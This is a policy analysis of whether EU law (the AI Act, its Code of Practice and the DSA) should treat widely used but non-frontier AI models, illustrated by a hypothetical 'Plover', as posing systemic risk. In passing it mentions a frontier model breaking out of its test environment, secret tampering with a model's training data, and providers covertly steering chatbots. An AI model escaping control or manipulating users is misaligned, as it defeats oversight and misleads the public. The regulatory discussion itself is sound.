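In October 2025, before it designated ChatGPT, the Commission said that large AI models could fall under the DSA if a provider integrated them into a designated service, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. This leaves out models that people mostly use outside designated services.

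Some of these models reach people through many medium-sized services. If ten search engines run on the same model and each has 10 million different users, the model reaches 100 million people, but none of the services is near the DSA threshold. The DSA has no procedure for adding up users across services that share a model. A fault in the model could affect more people than many designated platforms reach, but the DSA would not require any provider to assess the combined risk.

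Other products are not platforms or search engines. Plover has 50 million registered users in the EU, more than the DSA threshold, but many of them use it in an email program. Email and private messages generally fall outside the DSA's definition of an online platform because they do not spread information to the public. The same exclusion could apply to assistants in messaging apps. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 for its public Channels feature but left out private messaging, so a private conversation with an assistant there may not be part of the designated service.

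The DSA applies even less to models supplied to businesses. A bank does not become an online platform by using a model to assess loans, and neither does a hospital by using one to summarise patients' records. The AI Act may regulate the bank's system as high-risk, and data protection law applies to both organisations. But these rules deal with particular systems and uses, and do not require anyone to examine what would happen if the same model failed in hundreds of banks and hospitals at once.

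For models on phones and computers, the DMA can apply to the operating system or the virtual assistant if the company providing it is a gatekeeper. The company might then have to let people choose a competing assistant, which could reduce dependence on one model. The DMA would not require it to test whether its own assistant gives false medical advice. If people download an open-weight model and run it themselves, there may be no service to designate under either platform law.

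If such a model is also below the compute threshold and has no high-impact capabilities, its provider has to assess systemic risks only if the Commission designates the model under Annex XIII.

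## Should reach carry more weight than it does?

If the Commission designated Plover, its developer would have to check whether the model can help people build biological weapons, even though its capabilities are mediocre. It is much less certain that the developer would have to correct misleading answers, which are the main reason to worry about a model with 50 million users. The case for giving reach more weight therefore depends partly on whether designation would reduce the harms of wide use.

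### Which duties would help?

The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks fits these harms best. Article 55, reproduced in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, covers risks from a model's use as well as its development. Suppose Plover gives a dangerous answer to one health question in 100,000, and each user asks one such question a month. That makes one dangerous answer every two months with 50,000 users, and 500 a month with 50 million. The developer could retrain the model or filter its answers, and the correction would reach everyone at once if the developer runs the model on its own servers.

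Evaluation could help too, but it would need a different kind of test. Article 55 specifically mentions adversarial testing, but a slight bias in everyday answers shows up only when testers ask large numbers of everyday questions, preferably in many languages. Röttger and colleagues therefore see adversarial testing as mainly relevant to frontier capabilities. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is broader. Under it, companies that sign the code evaluate a model's "propensities" (what it tends to do) as well as its capabilities. The listed propensities include bias and a tendency to make things up.

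Incident reports suit sudden harms. Under the code, a provider has two days to report that its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. These deadlines run from the day the provider learns of its model's involvement. A shared fault that shut down hospital software would qualify, and so might a model that led dozens of employers to discriminate unlawfully. But the report must give the incident's start and end dates and identify who suffered harm, and a small shift in public opinion over two years has no clear start date and no identifiable victims.

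The cybersecurity duty helps least. It mainly prevents the theft of dangerous models, and the code exempts any model less capable than one that people can already download. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain nothing new, but it covers the whole security commitment, including measures against sabotage such as checking training data for tampering. Someone who secretly altered a popular model could mislead millions of people, even if the model had modest capabilities. The provider of such a model would still owe adequate cybersecurity under Article 55, but the code would not specify how to provide it.

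Designation for reach would also come too late for a model's first full risk assessment. Signatories carry out that assessment before they place the model on the market, but nobody can count its users until after its release. The delay matters little for a chatbot, because the provider can still change the model. If people have already downloaded the weights, however, the provider can improve only the next version.

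### How the Code of Practice treats reach

The code uses user numbers to judge risks, but apparently not to decide on its own that a risk is systemic. A signatory identifies systemic risks in three steps:

1. It lists risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The examples it must draw on include risks to democratic processes and non-discrimination, and risks from false content.
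2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. The possible sources include the numbers of business users and end-users, and the latter include people who use the model through another product.
3. It decides which of the risks are systemic.

The code divides the characteristics that matter for this decision into "essential" and "contributing" ones. One of the six contributing characteristics is that the risk increases with reach, and one of the three essential ones is that it is specific to high-impact capabilities. If Plover's stereotypes are no worse than those of any other language model, its developer could list them in step 1, note the 50 million users in step 2 and still drop them in step 3.

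Every signatory's list includes four risks regardless of this process: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A popular non-frontier model could most plausibly pose the last of these, which the code describes as the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. That description would cover a provider secretly instructing its chatbot to campaign for a party, but probably not an unintended slant in a chatbot's answers about rent control, because "strategic" implies planning.

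Before the code was final, the digital rights organisation CDT complained in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the draft's selected risks left out bias, discrimination and privacy, although recital 110 of the Act mentions them. Hacker and colleagues make much the same complaint about the final version. They accept that discrimination can still be included through the three-step process, but doubt that providers and the AI Office will give it much attention when four other risks are compulsory to assess.

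Röttger and colleagues assessed only the third draft of the code. They concluded that most of its duties were general enough to work for harms from reach, since a provider's report to the AI Office could cover tests for bias alongside tests for dangerous capabilities. That is still true of the final procedures, and the final text is slightly firmer on one point. The draft offered risks such as discrimination "for potential consideration", whereas signatories now have to draw on them when they compile their lists of risks. But the conclusion holds only in part, because a provider that could use the code to deal with harms from reach can instead rule them out as not specific to high-impact capabilities.

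The code works better for a popular model close to the frontier. If the Commission designated such a model because wide use multiplied a danger that advanced capabilities increase, that danger would also pass the test in step 3.

Wide use affects how much work a provider has to do once its model is in the tier. The provider's assessment has to cover model versions that are "used widely", even if they are not the most advanced. The provider also has to update its report if a change in how people use the model, or in which products include it, undermines the reasons for considering its risks acceptable. The code asks signatories to consider current adoption rates when they identify risks.

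Plover's developer could reduce the burden by comparing Plover, for each risk, with a "safe reference model", such as one of its own older models that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025. If Plover scored no higher on the relevant benchmarks and there was no other reason to think it more dangerous, the developer would not need outside evaluators for that risk. If it could show this generally, it would not have to publish a summary of its report either. These exemptions make sense for weapons risks, but they would leave the public with less information about a model that 50 million people use. The AI Office could answer that a much larger audience is itself a reason to consider Plover more dangerous than the older model, at least for risks that grow with reach, but the code doesn't settle whether that reason counts.

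### Objections to a reach trigger

Röttger and colleagues list three considerations that could count against using reach as a criterion, but leave it to others to weigh them. The first is that more providers would enter the tier, which might draw attention away from the most severe risks. For example, an official who spends a month examining Plover's answers about rent control has a month less to investigate a frontier model that has broken out of its test environment.

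But the current priorities also have a drawback. The Hugging Face blog post *EU AI Act*, on the code's first draft, argued that focusing heavily on risks with little scientific consensus would leave too few resources for risks with better recent evidence. This argument is now somewhat weaker, because the out-of-control cyberattacks of 2026 are recent evidence too. Dilution is a serious objection to putting popular models in the same tier as frontier models, but a weaker one to giving them separate and much lighter duties.

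The same post raised concerns about small and medium-sized developers. Where researchers have not agreed on how to reduce a risk, small developers cannot rely on shared or open methods, while large companies can assign staff to compliance. A reach trigger could add to that burden, since a small company can have a large audience. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations of a single systemic risk, and the provider of a designated model would start with four such risks. Supporters of a trigger can reply that smaller firms can write less detailed reports under the code and ask the AI Office for help, and that a threshold in the millions of users would exclude most of them. This reply is weaker for open-weight providers, which may earn nothing from a model's popularity and would lose their exemption from some of the ordinary documentation duties.

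Regulators would also need different expertise, because testing whether a model can find software vulnerabilities requires different skills from testing whether it treats Polish and Portuguese users equally well. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its powers took effect. However, the Commission already has relevant experience from examining risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights under the DSA. To use it, the Commission's platform and AI staff would have to work together, although the same people cannot do both jobs at once.

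The political objection is harder to answer. Röttger and colleagues warn that emphasizing bias could make the Act more contentious where people see bias as a social or political matter rather than a technical one. If the Commission told a provider that its model was too critical of immigration, or not critical enough, many people would call it censorship, with some justification. Griffin, whose work on the DSA is cited by Hacker and colleagues, expects that turning such value-laden concepts into concrete measures will always involve power struggles.

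One reply is to start with harms from errors that people can check whatever their politics, such as a wrong polling date or a wrong dose of paracetamol. For political slant, a duty to publish test results, which readers could judge for themselves, would be safer than a duty to reach an officially neutral position. This would leave some bias uncorrected, but that seems better than letting a regulator decide which opinions a popular model should express.

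Well-designed entry and exit rules could largely keep providers from moving in and out of the tier as their user numbers change each month. Röttger and colleagues suggest that companies should keep reporting until they can show that they have fallen below the reporting threshold, and the same idea would work for designation. For example, a model could enter after averaging more than 10 million monthly EU users for six months, and leave only after a year below 8 million. Capability status is also unstable, because a rival's release can change it overnight, while a user count at least depends on the model itself.

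Finally, a reach trigger would give two equally good models different duties because one was more popular. This could look like a penalty on success, and the provider of the less popular model might try to stay below the threshold. But a fixed compliance cost is small per user when the audience is large. At €2 million a year, it would be €2 per user for a model with a million users and 4 cents for Plover. The harm also grows with the audience, as in the example of the 500 dangerous answers a month. The objection is stronger against the present tier, where the provider of a popular weak model would pay for some tests unrelated to its popularity.

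### Harm after a model leaves the frontier

The best argument for giving reach more weight is that a model's everyday harm does not fall when someone else releases a better model. Plover would still give 500 dangerous answers a month. Hacker and colleagues call the loss of systemic-risk status after such a release a "moving target problem". They add that when progress slows and many models perform alike, it becomes unclear which ones count as the most advanced.

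A standard based on the frontier makes more sense for deliberate misuse. Someone planning a cyberattack will look for the best tool available, so an older model adds less danger once a better one is easy to get. Ordinary people instead use the assistant that came with their phone or email program, and many will keep using it for years.

The compute presumption hides part of the problem for now, because it keeps most large older models in the systemic-risk tier. The presumption never covered small models, so for them the gap exists from release.

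Hacker and colleagues argue that one of these harms, large-scale discrimination, fits the current definition of systemic risk, partly because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. But if wide use and trust make the risk systemic, a less advanced model with just as many trusting users should arguably be treated the same way. They see at best a "narrow road" into the definition for hallucinations, which become rarer as models improve. Both examples suggest that, for everyday harms, the definition is wrong to tie systemic risk to how advanced a model is.

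### What could the EU change?

The public debate in 2026 has mostly been about training compute. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the compute threshold, that the Commission had not committed to doing so, and that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note that listed the threshold review among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside. It was unclear whether this ruled out any change to the criteria in 2026. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their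 capabilities".

If the Commission raised the training-compute threshold to 10^26 operations, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, even if 60 million Europeans used it. A higher threshold would therefore increase the number of popular models that depend on designation.

| Option | Legal act needed | Widely used models it would add |
|---|---|---|
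| Leave the text alone | None, apart from a Commission decision for each model | At most a few that are close to the frontier |
| Publish guidance on weighing reach | Commission guidelines, which do not bind providers or courts | The same few, but more predictably |
| Raise the figure of 10,000 or add an end-user threshold | Delegated act amending Annex XIII | None automatically |
| Separate the definition of systemic risk from the rule on covered models | Amendment of the Act by Parliament and the Council | Depends on the new rule |
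| Create a lighter tier for widely used models | Amendment of the Act by Parliament and the Council | All models above the user threshold, including Plover |
| Rely on platform law | None for services that already qualify | Only models inside designated services |

Leaving the text alone requires no work and keeps the AI Office focused on frontier models, but providers still won't know how much a large user base counts towards designation. The Commission could reduce that uncertainty by issuing guidelines on how far behind the frontier a model can be and still qualify, and whether users of other companies' products count. This would be quick, and it would help even if the Commission concluded that reach should rarely matter. However, guidelines could not make a model like Plover eligible for designation if the definition excludes it.

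Changing the numbers in Annex XIII would improve the evidence without changing the legal test. The current presumption applies once a model is available to 10,000 business users, a threshold too low to single out the most widespread models. Hacker and colleagues distinguish the horizontal spread of risks among users from their vertical spread into products built on a model. Points (f) and (g) could follow that distinction. Point (f) would count businesses that run a working product on the model, with a threshold above 10,000, and point (g) would count active end-users in the EU, with a threshold in the millions.

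Röttger and colleagues expect a few models to have most of the users, so a high threshold could catch the most important ones and leave out the many models with few users. Without the monthly reports they propose, though, any threshold the Commission chose now would be a guess.

Hacker and colleagues propose that the Act define systemic risk by its effects on people and society, and state separately which models have to meet the Article 55 duties. Legislators could still limit those duties to certain models for practical reasons, such as sparing small companies or concentrating enforcement, without implying that other models are harmless. The change would also remove a contradiction in the Act, under which a provider might have to mitigate risks that its model, by definition, cannot present.

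Their proposal would not necessarily cover popular models, however. Their examples of possible limits are training compute, benchmark results, release date and company size, but not user numbers. They would also delete the requirement of a significant impact on the Union market, because they think harm to rights or to society should be enough. The current definition mentions reach only as a possible cause of that impact, so legislators who followed this advice and wanted reach to matter would have to mention it elsewhere, most sensibly in the rule on which models are covered.

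A lighter tier of obligations would fit the harms better than designation does. It could apply to every model with more than, say, 10 million monthly users in the EU, whatever its capabilities. Providers would test answers to everyday questions for factual errors and unequal quality across languages, publish the results, report serious incidents and warn business customers about known faults. They would not have to test whether a model helps with weapons unless it was also in the upper tier. If all providers used some of the same test questions, researchers could also find errors that popular models share, which designating a single model would not reveal.

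This proposal resembles the tier for systems "used at scale" that the Council presidency suggested in October 2023, except that it would apply to models. Parliament and the Council would have to adopt it and also require app makers and cloud companies to report user numbers. That need not take many years, since the Digital Omnibus on AI went from proposal to law in about eight months. Agreement would probably be harder to reach, though, because this proposal would add duties, whereas the omnibus postponed them.

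Platform law already covers the largest public services, and the Commission can use it without waiting for a new law. Hacker and colleagues consider the DSA better prepared for the future in one respect, because a platform's duties do not depend on whether it is among the most advanced. They also want providers to assess platform and AI risks together, including risks that arise only from the combination, such as when a recommendation system spreads a model's biased answers, and the Commission could encourage this under existing law. Platform law would still not cover Plover in the email program or the models that banks and hospitals use.

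On balance, reach should not carry much more weight in the present systemic-risk tier. That tier's duties are mostly designed for dangerous capabilities, and the code gives providers an easy way to exclude the harms that grow with popularity. For now, the Commission should use the DSA for the largest services and explain how it would treat popular models close to the frontier. If legislators reopen the Act, they should seriously consider a lighter tier, beginning with factual errors and with faults that spread through many services. The evidence that unintended bias changes society is still too weak to justify more than testing and publication.
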